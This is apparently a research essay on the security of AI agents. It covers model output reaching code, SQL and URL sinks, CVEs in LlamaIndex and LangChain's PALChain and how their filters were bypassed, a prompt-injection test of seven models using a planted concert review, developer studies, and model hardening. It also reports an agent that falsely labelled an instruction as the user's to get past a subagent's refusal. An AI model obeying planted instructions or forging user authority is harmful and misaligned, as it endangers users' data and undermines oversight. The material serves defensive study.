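Permissions limit what a component can do, but they don't stop it from treating the model's output as a command. This is a "taint-style" flaw, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation. Programmers have dealt with such flaws in web forms for decades. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes language models as a possible new source of untrusted input to the same sensitive operations. Builders can easily overlook it because the text seems to come from their own system. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) adds that other software often processes a model's response automatically, without anyone reading it first.

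The right repair depends on whether the receiving program should treat the output as data or run it.

### Output that should only be data

An order number or a chat reply should never run as code. Builders can prevent this whatever the model writes, but each place the output is used needs its own method.

Web applications can encode model output so that browsers display it as text instead of running it as code. In 2024, according to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got the model on DeepSeek's chat site to produce a reply containing a script, which the site inserted into its page without encoding. The script could then read the token that kept the user logged in. Many chatbots need to show links and bold text, which full encoding would turn into visible markup, so their pages need a sanitiser that keeps a short list of harmless elements and removes the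 rest. If the application saves replies in tickets or reports, it has to encode them there too, or a script may run later in a colleague's browser.

A template engine fills the gaps in a prepared page or email. Using a model's reply as the template is dangerous because the engine evaluates any expressions in it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an agent application that did this with Jinja2, a template engine for Python, allowing an attacker to run operating-system commands. The fix can be as simple as using a fixed template and passing the reply as a value for one of its gaps.

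For a database, the application puts the model's text into a parameterised query. For a shell command, it can similarly start one fixed program and pass the model's text as separate arguments, so the shell never interprets that text. The application still needs to check the arguments, since many programs have options that write files or start other programs.

An MCP server for Amazon's cloud lacked this protection. Its tool was meant to run AWS commands, but an attacker could add a second command of any kind (CVE-2025-5277). Such servers often run on a developer's own computer, where outsiders can't reach them. An attacker could get around this by planting text in a code repository and waiting for the developer's coding assistant to read it.

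Escaping doesn't protect URL fetchers, because a well-formed address can still point to an internal page that only the company's own servers can reach. In the safest design, the model supplies only an identifier, such as an event number, and the application builds the address. If the tool has to accept addresses from the model, the application should check each one against an allowlist and reject redirects and private network addresses. Unit 42 found a flaw of this kind in LangChain, which responded by adding a user-controlled allowlist of domains. Network rules that block outgoing requests by default add a second layer of protection.

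Checks belong at the sink, where text is run or otherwise used, because the text can pass through several tools first. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular open-source agent applications, and 302 of them involved more than one tool. An agent might download a page, save it as a file and later run the file. A builder who checked only the first tool call would miss this.

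### Output that has to run

A text-to-SQL feature lets a manager ask which products sold best last month and has the model write the database query. Encoding that query as data would make it useless, because the database has to run it. Parameterized queries can't help either, because the model writes the whole query.

The builder can still restrict what the query does. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database role, a list of permitted tables, and a check that parses the query and rejects destructive operations. For generated programs, the usual protection is a sandbox with no access to the host computer's files or credentials. However, a read-only role can still expose everything it can read, and a sandbox doesn't protect data that the builder copied into it.

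Most of the 41 model-dependent flaws that Ma and colleagues identified belong to this second case. Some of the 52 flaws from unfiltered tool arguments that Shen and colleagues found probably do too.

This weakens the argument that builders merely forgot a standard precaution, though some could have avoided running generated text at all. For example, a feature that only does arithmetic can use a calculator that accepts numbers and operators instead of a full programming language.

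### LlamaIndex and generated SQL

LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL feature inserted a user's question and a description of the database into a prompt, extracted the query from the model's answer and ran it. A user could therefore ask in ordinary English to delete a table, and the database might delete it. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2024-23751 in January 2024. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

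Shen and colleagues report that the maintainer left the risk to developers who use the feature and also cited the project's security policy, which generally excluded SQL flaws from CVE numbers and rewards. The security company Snyk later withdrew its advisory. Snyk's *SQL Injection* (2024) now carries a note that the issue "was deemed not a vulnerability" and lists no fixed version. The CVE entry remains, so a researcher's count of flaws would depend on which database they used.

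LlamaIndex handled a more conventional flaw differently. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1793* (2025) describes SQL injection in several of its connections to vector stores, the databases from which applications retrieve documents by similarity. This flaw also scored 9.8 and has the same CWE number. LlamaIndex fixed it in version 0.12.28, according to AhnLab's *Run-llama Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-1793)*. Users lose no functionality when an ordinary injection flaw is fixed, because nobody needs their data to run as a command, whereas the text-to-SQL feature exists to turn a user's words into commands.

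LlamaIndex did restrict generated SQL in another case. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-12911* describes a flaw that let attackers create files or overload the system through generated queries. Ma and colleagues explain that the developers used a SQLite feature to block particular kinds of action while still allowing ordinary reads. This worked because answering questions about data doesn't require creating files. But whether a query should be able to delete a table depends on the product, and LlamaIndex's developers can't know that in advance.

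LlamaIndex's documentation now warns that running arbitrary SQL can be a security risk and suggests restricted roles, read-only databases and sandboxing. These are good precautions, but builders have to apply them themselves.

### PALChain's filters

LangChain's PALChain has a model write a short Python program to solve a reasoning or arithmetic problem, then runs the program and returns the result. At first, it ran the program without any checks. GitLab's July 2023 advisory, *CVE-2023-36258*, records that an attacker could use PALChain to execute arbitrary code.

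LangChain's developers added a filter that checked each program and rejected certain imports and functions. In October, GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) recorded a way around it, which CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024) lists with a severity of 9.8. The developers extended the filter, and the following February GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) recorded a way around the new version. They blocked this too, but one of them acknowledged that a filter that lists forbidden operations can never guarantee safety. Python offers many routes to the same dangerous function, and an attacker needs only one that the developers missed. A filter that allowed only listed operations would be safer, but too restrictive for many users.

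Meanwhile, the developers had moved PALChain out of the main LangChain package. Chase (2023), in *remove CVEs*, proposed moving all code with CVE entries to an experimental package, with "Zero changes to functionality". Ten days later, LangChain (2023) announced the new package under a headline that began "Goodbye CVEs". The experimental package already appears in the October and February advisories, so the move came before them and the filters kept failing after it. Shen and colleagues instead present the move as the end of the failed repairs. The move separated PALChain from the code LangChain wanted people to use in production, but did not make PALChain safer.

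The developers also had a technical reason for making users responsible. In LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, they explain that effective isolation has to be outside the Python process running the package. Whoever deploys the application therefore has to set it up. This is a strong argument for the builder's responsibility, although LangChain could still choose what happens when a builder doesn't set up isolation.

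LangChain eventually changed that as well. In its last documented version, PALChain will not run until the builder sets an option that explicitly allows dangerous code. In its notes on the code, LangChain concedes that the filters "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and tells builders not to use PALChain on untrusted input.

LangChain has since begun retiring the whole experimental package. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed the package's code repository as archived and no longer maintained. It also counted about 2.5 million downloads of the package in the previous month. That count doesn't show how many people still use PALChain, because automated systems account for many downloads and the package contains much else. Anyone who does still use PALChain can't count on a fix if someone finds another way around the filter.

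### One flawed application and seven models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested how much the choice of model matters when the surrounding code is insecure. They built TicketOracle, a concert website with an assistant whose only tool fetched whatever address the model supplied. An administrative service on the same machine trusted any request from that machine. The assistant could reach this service, which outsiders couldn't access directly.

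In four of the five attack scenarios, the attacker typed a request into the chat to find out which services were running, read private user records, delete data, or make a similar change through a page that returned an empty response. In the fifth, the attacker planted an instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an ordinary customer asked about the event. The researchers tried each scenario ten times per model in April 2026. They ran the review attack with both a basic system prompt and a hardened one that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

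| Model | Find services | Read records | Delete data | Change data, empty response | Planted review, basic prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
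| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Successful attacks out of ten.*

With the basic prompt, 143 of the 280 direct attacks succeeded, and every success depended on the tool accepting any address. If the application had built each address from an event number, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend, none of the seven models could have reached the administrative service. This supports the view that application builders are to blame.

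But the application was the same in every row, and it was completely exposed with Llama and leaked nothing with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. A builder who made the mistake but chose one of those two models would have escaped all of these attacks. This supports the case for hardening models, because a better model can protect customers of a badly built product.

A builder would find it hard to predict how much protection a particular model gives. GPT-oss and Gemini deleted data in every attempt when the server confirmed the deletion, but never made the change when the server returned an empty response. Qwen and DeepSeek followed almost every direct request but ignored the planted review.

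The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. Each model's ten attempts took place in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers, and a model that has refused once may keep refusing. Claude's refusals became shorter as the attempts went on. Even ten independent failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The researchers also didn't tailor their attacks to the more resistant models, though a determined attacker would.

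The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack. It also protected GPT-oss against the planted review, but Llama's failures rose from six to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that hardening made the attack on Llama more effective, but they had also strengthened the attack by adding to the review a false announcement that the list of permitted addresses had grown. That change could explain the increase.

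### A test of automated repair

Builders also have to repair these flaws. Ma and colleagues tested how well AI coding agents could do this, comparing the 41 flaws that attackers exploit through the model with 75 flaws in similar software that they can exploit without it. They combined five repair systems with four models, making 20 configurations. Two of the systems handled only Python, so they attempted fewer flaws.

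A repair counted as successful if it blocked every test attack and the software still passed all tests of its normal functions. The test attacks used fixed malicious outputs instead of a live model, so a model's refusal to produce such outputs couldn't make a bad repair look successful.

On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that run through the model and 36.6% of the others. The OpenHands system with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired the most flaws of the first kind, and its gap was much smaller. It repaired 22 of the 41 flaws that run through the model (54%) and 42 of the 75 others (56%). Newer models would probably repair more of both kinds.

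Other differences between the two groups of flaws may also explain some of the gap. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, the odds of a successful repair were 40–44% lower for flaws that run through the model. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the odds were only 22% lower. Consistent with the main result, human developers changed a median of 43 lines to repair these flaws and 14 to repair the others.

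The success rates also differed greatly by type of flaw. Pooling the attempts of all 20 configurations gives these figures:

| What the software does with the model's output | Flaws | Repairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Runs generated code or expressions | 20 | 34% |
| Runs generated database queries | 7 | 12% |
| Lets the model choose tools or fill in their inputs | 7 | 10% |
| Displays the output | 4 | 8% |
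| Parses the output or passes it on | 3 | 55% |

Display flaws have the lowest rate, although encoding is a complete solution when the output is plain text. There are only four of these flaws, too few to support a firm conclusion. In one of them, ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, displayed model-written HTML with sanitising switched off. The repair agent encoded messages where the program normally prepared them, but already formatted messages took another path and skipped the encoding. The human developers turned sanitising back on at the final display, which every message had to pass through.

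An agent made a similar mistake with the LlamaIndex flaw that allowed file creation. Its fix rejected any query containing certain words, which also blocked harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. In both cases, the agent filtered the text before it reached the sink, while the human developers changed what the sink would accept.

Most failed repairs were partly successful. Depending on the repair system, 27–44% of the failures left the software working but still open to attack, and another 11–25% stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate function.

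The 34% figure for generated code may be too optimistic. Ma and colleagues tested several variants of each attack, but a patch could pass by blocking only those. PALChain's filters also blocked the attacks its developers knew about.

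## What builders know and what they do

Code and permission settings show what builders did, but not why. A builder might not know that a practice is unsafe, might know but have no time to change it, or might follow a tool's documentation and reasonably assume the result is secure. Training would help a builder who doesn't know, but would do little for one who has no time, and a builder who followed the documentation needs better documentation or a better tool. To find out which explanation is most common, researchers have interviewed builders, read their forum posts and surveyed the organisations that employ them.

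### Independent developers in China

For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China who had each built at least one agent independently, alone or in small groups. They chose them from 80 people who completed a screening survey, leaving out those who built agents for a company. Most of the 28 had answered advertisements on the social networks Rednote (20) and WeChat (6). Only one had a background in security or privacy. Thirteen had built their agents themselves or called a model's interface directly, and eight used platforms that require little or no programming, such as Coze and Dify.

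The interviews lasted 40 minutes on average. They began with open questions about what could go wrong with the participant's own agent and where its users' data went, then moved on to working methods and tools. The interviewers named particular attacks, such as prompt injection, only later, to avoid influencing the earlier answers.

The developers talked mostly about problems a user would notice, such as false answers and harmful content. One worried about what a curious child might ask a learning app. Only one person brought up prompt injection without being asked, comparing it to older attacks on databases. Eight recognised that people could use crafted prompts against an agent, for example to extract its stored documents or its builder's instructions. One of the eight had seen a viewer's comment make an on-screen AI character meow.

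Zhang and colleagues call the developers "blind to" prompt injection, which is stronger than these counts justify. Some had clearly come across it, but few thought of it as something to design against. The interview script has no questions about message roles or output encoding, so the study can't show how many of the 28 had made those mistakes.

Thirteen of the developers had written their own safeguards, including encryption code and modules for anonymising data, and few used specialised security tools. The developers largely blamed a lack of security education, which had left them unaware that such tools existed. Ten had restricted their agents to fixed workflows because they worried about hallucinations. Fixed workflows also limit the actions a planted instruction can trigger, so these builders may have reduced a security risk while trying to improve reliability.

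Most builders accepted in principle that they were responsible for their products' security, but nine put off the work until the product grew or someone threatened it. Ten passed at least part of the responsibility to others, such as cloud providers, model companies or users. Six had left out checks on their own servers because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default. Some complained that platforms use their sign-up agreements to make developers liable. If a builder and a platform each believe that the other is responsible, neither adds the check.

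These 28 people don't represent agent builders in general. They volunteered, described their own behaviour and worked outside companies. Zhang and colleagues think volunteers may be more engaged than other independent developers, in which case awareness could be even lower among those who didn't volunteer. Chinese law, which participants found less specific than European privacy law, may also have affected their answers. The paper quotes a participant numbered 30 but lists only 28, so its details need some caution. Even in a random sample, one person in 28 would be consistent with a true share of up to about 18%. The findings probably apply best to other people who build alone without security training. They provide little evidence about the teams behind Codex or Claude Code, whose harnesses also put text in questionable roles.

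### Developers at IBM

Developers in a large company knew more but often did not act on what they knew. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for *The Perils of Agency*, spending about an hour with each. Each developer ranked five risks that applied to their own agent, then chose one that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, consequences and the controls they had used. Everyone interviewed had already worked on such risks, so they were probably more aware of them than the average builder.

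Fourteen of the 35 worried that an agent would leak confidential or personal information, and ten worried that it would misuse or damage the systems connected to it. One developer's agent alarmed the company's cybersecurity team by trying to delete a computer's root folder. Another developer, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted protection from prompt injection at every step.

Even so, the developers typically relied on instructions in the prompt to set limits, including on what each user was allowed to see. One developer already knew that an agent can break such rules and said they are therefore "not really constraints".

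The developers gave these reasons for leaving risks unaddressed:

| Reason | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Controls take engineering work to build and maintain | 22 |
| The risk belonged to another team or fell outside their role | 15 |
| Controls make the agent less useful, flexible or accurate | 12 |
| Other business goals came first | 10 |
| There was too little time | 9 |
| Extra checks cost computing time and money | 6 |
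| Teams had conflicting priorities | 6 |

One team's agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability in its code. The team that owned the tool did not prioritize fixing it, so the agent's developers had to find a workaround. An outside analyst might call this a builder's mistake, which would be accurate if "builder" means the company but unfair to the agent's developers.

Nine of the 35 developers described access controls. Some gave the agent the same data permissions as its user, and one kept an agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search. The other 26 may have had access controls too, because each developer mapped the controls for only one risk.

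The developers also doubted the available controls. Thirteen said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist. Seventeen worried about inconsistency, since many controls, such as a second model that checks the first, are unpredictable in the same way as the agent. These are reasonable complaints about general-purpose agents, but they don't explain why a database account would have more access than a simple lookup needs.

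The independent developers often lacked knowledge, while the IBM developers mostly lacked time, authority or a security control they trusted. The two studies used different questions and methods, so this contrast is suggestive at best.

### What developers ask about

Forum posts avoid one weakness of interviews, which is that people may try to impress the researcher. *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (Asgari, Panichella and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort 3,191 Stack Overflow questions and 64,098 GitHub issues about agents into topics. None of the seven Stack Overflow topics or 13 GitHub topics was labelled security. About a fifth of the Stack Overflow questions were about installation and conflicts between software packages.

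The closest topic on GitHub, which the researchers named "Policy & Template Enforcement Friction", covered guardrails, templates and validation rules. It accounted for 9% of issues, which were among the hardest to resolve. Developers therefore do encounter controls, often when one interferes with something they want the agent to do.

The lack of a security topic is weak evidence that builders ignore security. Software that groups posts by their common words can put a rare subject into a larger topic. Builders also have no reason to ask about a danger they haven't heard of, so this data can't distinguish low interest from low awareness.

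In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025) collected about 2.2 million discussions from AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face. About 1% contained explicit security terms such as "vulnerability", but a classifier trained to recognise security problems described in other words found 312,868 discussions, or 14%.

That share depends on a broad definition that includes accidents as well as attacks, and the researchers tested the classifier on only 100 posts. The projects also include much AI software that isn't an agent. Still, the gap between 1% and 14% suggests that developers often discuss security problems without calling them that, much as the independent developers in China spoke of malfunctions. Nguyen and colleagues read 753 of the posts closely and found few concrete solutions to problems with models and data, so even developers who recognise such a problem may not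 find an answer.

Experience in security doesn't necessarily help with agents either. In a user study for *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), even participants who had worked in security or software development showed limited awareness of the risks from MCP settings, tool descriptions and injected text. Eighty percent of participants wanted the platforms that list MCP servers to act as gatekeepers. The researchers' test showed that these platforms often can't thoroughly audit new servers, so users who rely on them for protection may not get it.

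### What organisations allow

What builders do also depends on the limits their employers and customers set or fail to set. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, an October article for the news site Help Net Security, Zorz (2026) reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

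The 70% figure covers organisations that have handed some decisions to agents, possibly minor ones, and does not mean that their agents generally act without human sign-off. Only about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment unsupervised.

The survey gives more direct evidence of pressure. In it, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, the company that published the survey, told Zorz that defining what a new agent may do is hard, and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

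Illumio sells products for containing breaches, as Security MEA's *Illumio Redefines Breach Containment for the AI Era* describes, so it has an interest in this conclusion. In Illumio's *Global study exposes critical gap between cyberattack detection and containment*, Nandakumara promotes microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones so that an intruder can't move freely between them. A survey that finds too few limits on access helps sell such products. But some of the results don't help Illumio's sales. Only 27% of respondents said that the most advanced AI had made segmentation more important, according to Lagonsin's *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (2026).

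Lagonsin also reports that 76% of organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. This total includes bad advice that would have created a risk only if someone had followed it. The 24% who said AI had accessed data it should not have are more relevant to builders. An agent can usually reach only what its credentials allow, so many of these cases probably involved overly broad permissions.

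Most respondents seem to know that they should limit what AI can access, which 69% said matters more than predicting every threat. But only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Others may also define permitted actions but rank two other controls higher. Guardrails built into the AI itself were among the most popular choices. Many organisations rely heavily on the agent following its instructions, as did the IBM developers who wrote permissions into prompts.

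Another survey found a larger gap between belief and practice. The research company Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 enterprise IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for agents and APIs. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 61% were confident without having done that work.

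Some of them may be right by luck. According to Cequence, the remaining agents run on broad standing permissions that organisations review periodically, rarely or never. Grouping permissions that someone reviews every month with ones that everyone has forgotten makes the result look worse.

Organisations would also struggle to notice when an agent's access is too broad. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

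Some companies may be growing more careful. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% already let automated tests approve some production changes without human review or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect a different set of respondents.

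These surveys covered managers and security leaders, who approve agents or try to control them afterwards. They did not cover builders' reasons for writing particular code, so they are better evidence about incentives than about what builders know.

### The argument over "developer mistake"

Researchers in usable security, who study whether people can use security tools correctly, often object to calling developers the weakest link. An investigator who looks only at the last person to touch the code may never ask why the unsafe option was the easiest, or why nobody paid for a review. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the homemade safeguards of their 28 developers to poor training, weak platform support and scarce resources rather than to individual failings.

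That framing is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it. Zhang and colleagues adopted it partly to protect participants' reputations, and it depends largely on what developers said about themselves. People explaining their own neglect will naturally mention a lack of time or poor tools.

Evidence from the tools themselves is stronger. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports 68 vulnerabilities in internet-connected MCP servers and traces them to the protocol's design. MCP's designers made the protocol for programs on one computer, then added web connections without matching security defaults. The tools for deploying servers don't make the consequences clear either, so a builder could follow the normal steps and put a server online without seeing a warning. Similarly, a builder could use LlamaIndex's chat component as documented and give retrieved text the system role, or accept the broad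 role that AWS's starter toolkit created.

Incentives also affected software security before AI agents. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Danilova and colleagues in which freelance programmers failed to identify traditional vulnerabilities unless a client explicitly prompted them. This suggests that some of them could find the flaws but didn't consider doing so part of the job.

The reply is that builders can't blame new technology for practices that engineers already knew were unsafe. Suppose the shop's order lookup, refund tool and stock reports all share one administrator credential. That would be dangerous even without a language model. Engineers advised against such accounts long before agents existed, so the builder could have avoided this one without understanding prompt injection.

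Time pressure is a weak defence for running a simple lookup through an administrator account, because setting up a restricted account takes little work. A junior developer has a better defence if the company provides only the administrator account and won't issue another. In that case the company has made the mistake, and retraining the developer would not fix it.

The label "developer mistake" therefore fits some integration problems much better than others. It fits a shared administrator credential and a web page that inserts replies as raw HTML, because builders had known and workable alternatives. It fits less well when an agent must run generated code, since even experienced framework maintainers have failed to filter such code safely. It is least fair for many cases of role misassignment, because the roles differ between providers and the advice has changed. A builder who carefully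 followed Estévez's 2025 advice to put untrusted data in the user role could now be breaking Anthropic's rule.

Someone has to answer for an agent, whoever made the mistake. Nandakumara told Zorz that the organisation that switches an agent on is accountable for what it does, and that the business leader who approved its use should own the outcome. The IBM developers disagreed about whether users are to blame. One thought an office worker would be at fault if the agent worked badly, while another said nobody would want to fire an employee for an agent's error.

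## How far hardening the model has come

Builders who lack the time, knowledge or authority to repair an integration would still be fairly safe if the model ignored planted instructions. Model makers try to achieve this by hardening the model, which means training it or filtering its input so that it follows such instructions less often. But each method depends on how the builder has connected the model, and the published test results are easy to misread.

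### The main methods

One way to harden a model is to train it on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message roles by authority. Trainers write examples in which a user's message conflicts with the system message, and reward the model for following the system message. The builder has to put trusted rules, and nothing else, in the system message.

Another method separates untrusted data from the user's request. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compares three versions. StruQ separates the two with special delimiters. SecAlign uses preference training, in which the model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favor the one that does not obey a planted instruction. Meta SecAlign, from Facebook's parent company, combines preference training with an extra message role called "input" for outside data.

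A builder who wants this protection has to use a model trained for it and sort every piece of text into the right role, which is difficult. Suppose a user tells an assistant to do whatever the landlord's latest email asks. The email is outside data, but it also contains instructions the user wants followed. If the builder labels it as data, a well-trained model may ignore the landlord's request. If the builder gives it the user's role, anyone who can imitate the landlord gains the user's authority.

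OpenAI also uses adversarial training, with an attacker model called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then trains the model it wants to harden to resist the attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. This requires no extra work from application builders. However, OpenAI's tests of indirect injection deliver the malicious text through a tool, so the results may not apply to products that put outside text elsewhere in the model's input.

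A classifier is a separate model that reads text before the agent does and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Builders can put one in front of any model, but they have to send every source of outside text through it and decide what happens when it raises an alarm. Even a good classifier can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a day, ten of which contain planted instructions. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms a day, or about 11 for every attack it catches.

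Other classifiers screen what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a case from the company's own use. A subagent, which handles part of a larger task, refused to post a code review because the request came from another agent, not the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with an instruction falsely presented as the user's. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to decide which commands may run, blocked the command. Anthropic found circumventions of this general kind in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The first subagent had correctly distinguished the agent's request from a user's, but a model can only follow the role labels it receives, and in this case another model supplied a false one.

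### What models learn in place of roles

Training a model on roles may also fail less visibly, if the model learns to recognise attacks without learning to use the roles. Most tests can't detect this because they put every malicious instruction in the user's message. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) moved the instruction to see whether the model's response would change.

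Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on data modelled on a published instruction-hierarchy scheme. In each test, the system message told the model when to refuse a request, and an added line cancelled that rule. A model that uses roles should ignore the line when it comes from a user and accept it when it comes from the system message, since builders may change their own rules. Before training, the model refused 100% of the time when the line came from a user and 74% when it came from the system message. After training, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the training had made it less sensitive to roles.

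Wang and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or a request. For instance, the system message might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's text might be "What if humans could live forever?" The model should classify the question rather than answer it. None of the examples contained attacks, so the model couldn't pass the later security tests by memorizing what attacks look like.

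After the training, the model resisted 90% of one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, up from 10%. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely corrected this. On a harder set of extraction attacks, the original training had raised resistance from 4% to only 33%, and adding the swapped examples raised it to 96%.

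The model also relied on position, treating the text nearest the start of the prompt as the instruction and giving everything after it roughly equal weight. When the researchers put a few general sentences ahead of the main instruction, performance on a simplified attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place had a similar effect. Many real system prompts open with a description of the company and state the rules later, so a builder could label everything correctly and still weaken the model's defences.

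More varied training data reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect a model trained this way to learn new shortcuts. They prefer to leave a gap in the position numbers between the system text and the user's text, which gives the model a clearer signal of where one role ends, and they report substantial improvements. Only someone who trains the model can make this change.

These models are small and old, and current ones may not have the same two shortcuts. But the general problem has probably persisted, because Ye and colleagues found more recently that leading models infer the source of text largely from its style.

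The GPT-3.5 result implies that a model that recognises familiar attacks regardless of role would give some protection even to careless builders, such as a shop that puts reviews in the system message. But the same behaviour would sometimes make the model disregard legitimate instructions from builders who label their text correctly, and the model would be weak against attacks unlike those in its training.

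### Results for recent models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The earlier figure matches the 3.77% failure rate that TechRepublic gives for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same year. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18 between the two models. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections in tests.

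The attacks came from OpenAI's automated GPT-Red evaluations, and the indirect figure is an average over single queries. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so part of the gain may be specific to that style of attack. OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get harmful help from the model) included some attackers not used in training, and the model did well against those too. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the finished product, but it does not specify whether those safeguards were on for the injection tests.

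GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the same family, has a weaker record. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for Sol: 97.13% for indirect injection and 99.99% for direct attacks. If OpenAI tested both models with comparable attacks, Sol follows planted instructions about 14 times as often as Astra. A builder who chooses Sol, perhaps to save money, would lose most of the recent improvement.

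Anthropic's results come from different tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Claude Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing the system card, gives adaptive attackers a 0.41% success rate in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The test is demanding because adaptive attackers change their approach in response to what the model does. Fable 5 is two versions older than the current Fable 5.2.

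These figures don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safer, because the two companies used different attackers and tasks and may have counted successes differently. The percentages also don't measure the chance that a real product will be breached, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's. That chance also depends on how often anyone attacks the product and what the agent can do.

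Results can also vary widely with the product around the model. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, showed persistent attackers getting past its defences more than half the time. Shortly before that model's release, the security company PromptArmor showed that planted text could make Cowork, an Anthropic agent, leak private data despite its sandbox. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, so a builder could not have avoided it by paying for the more capable model.

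### One per cent, a hundred times

Attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker will average one success per 100 attempts, but some series of 100 will contain several and others none.

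| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The first and third rows use the indirect failure rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The improvement helps a lot against an attacker who tries ten or a hundred times, but much less against one who can try thousands of times at little cost.

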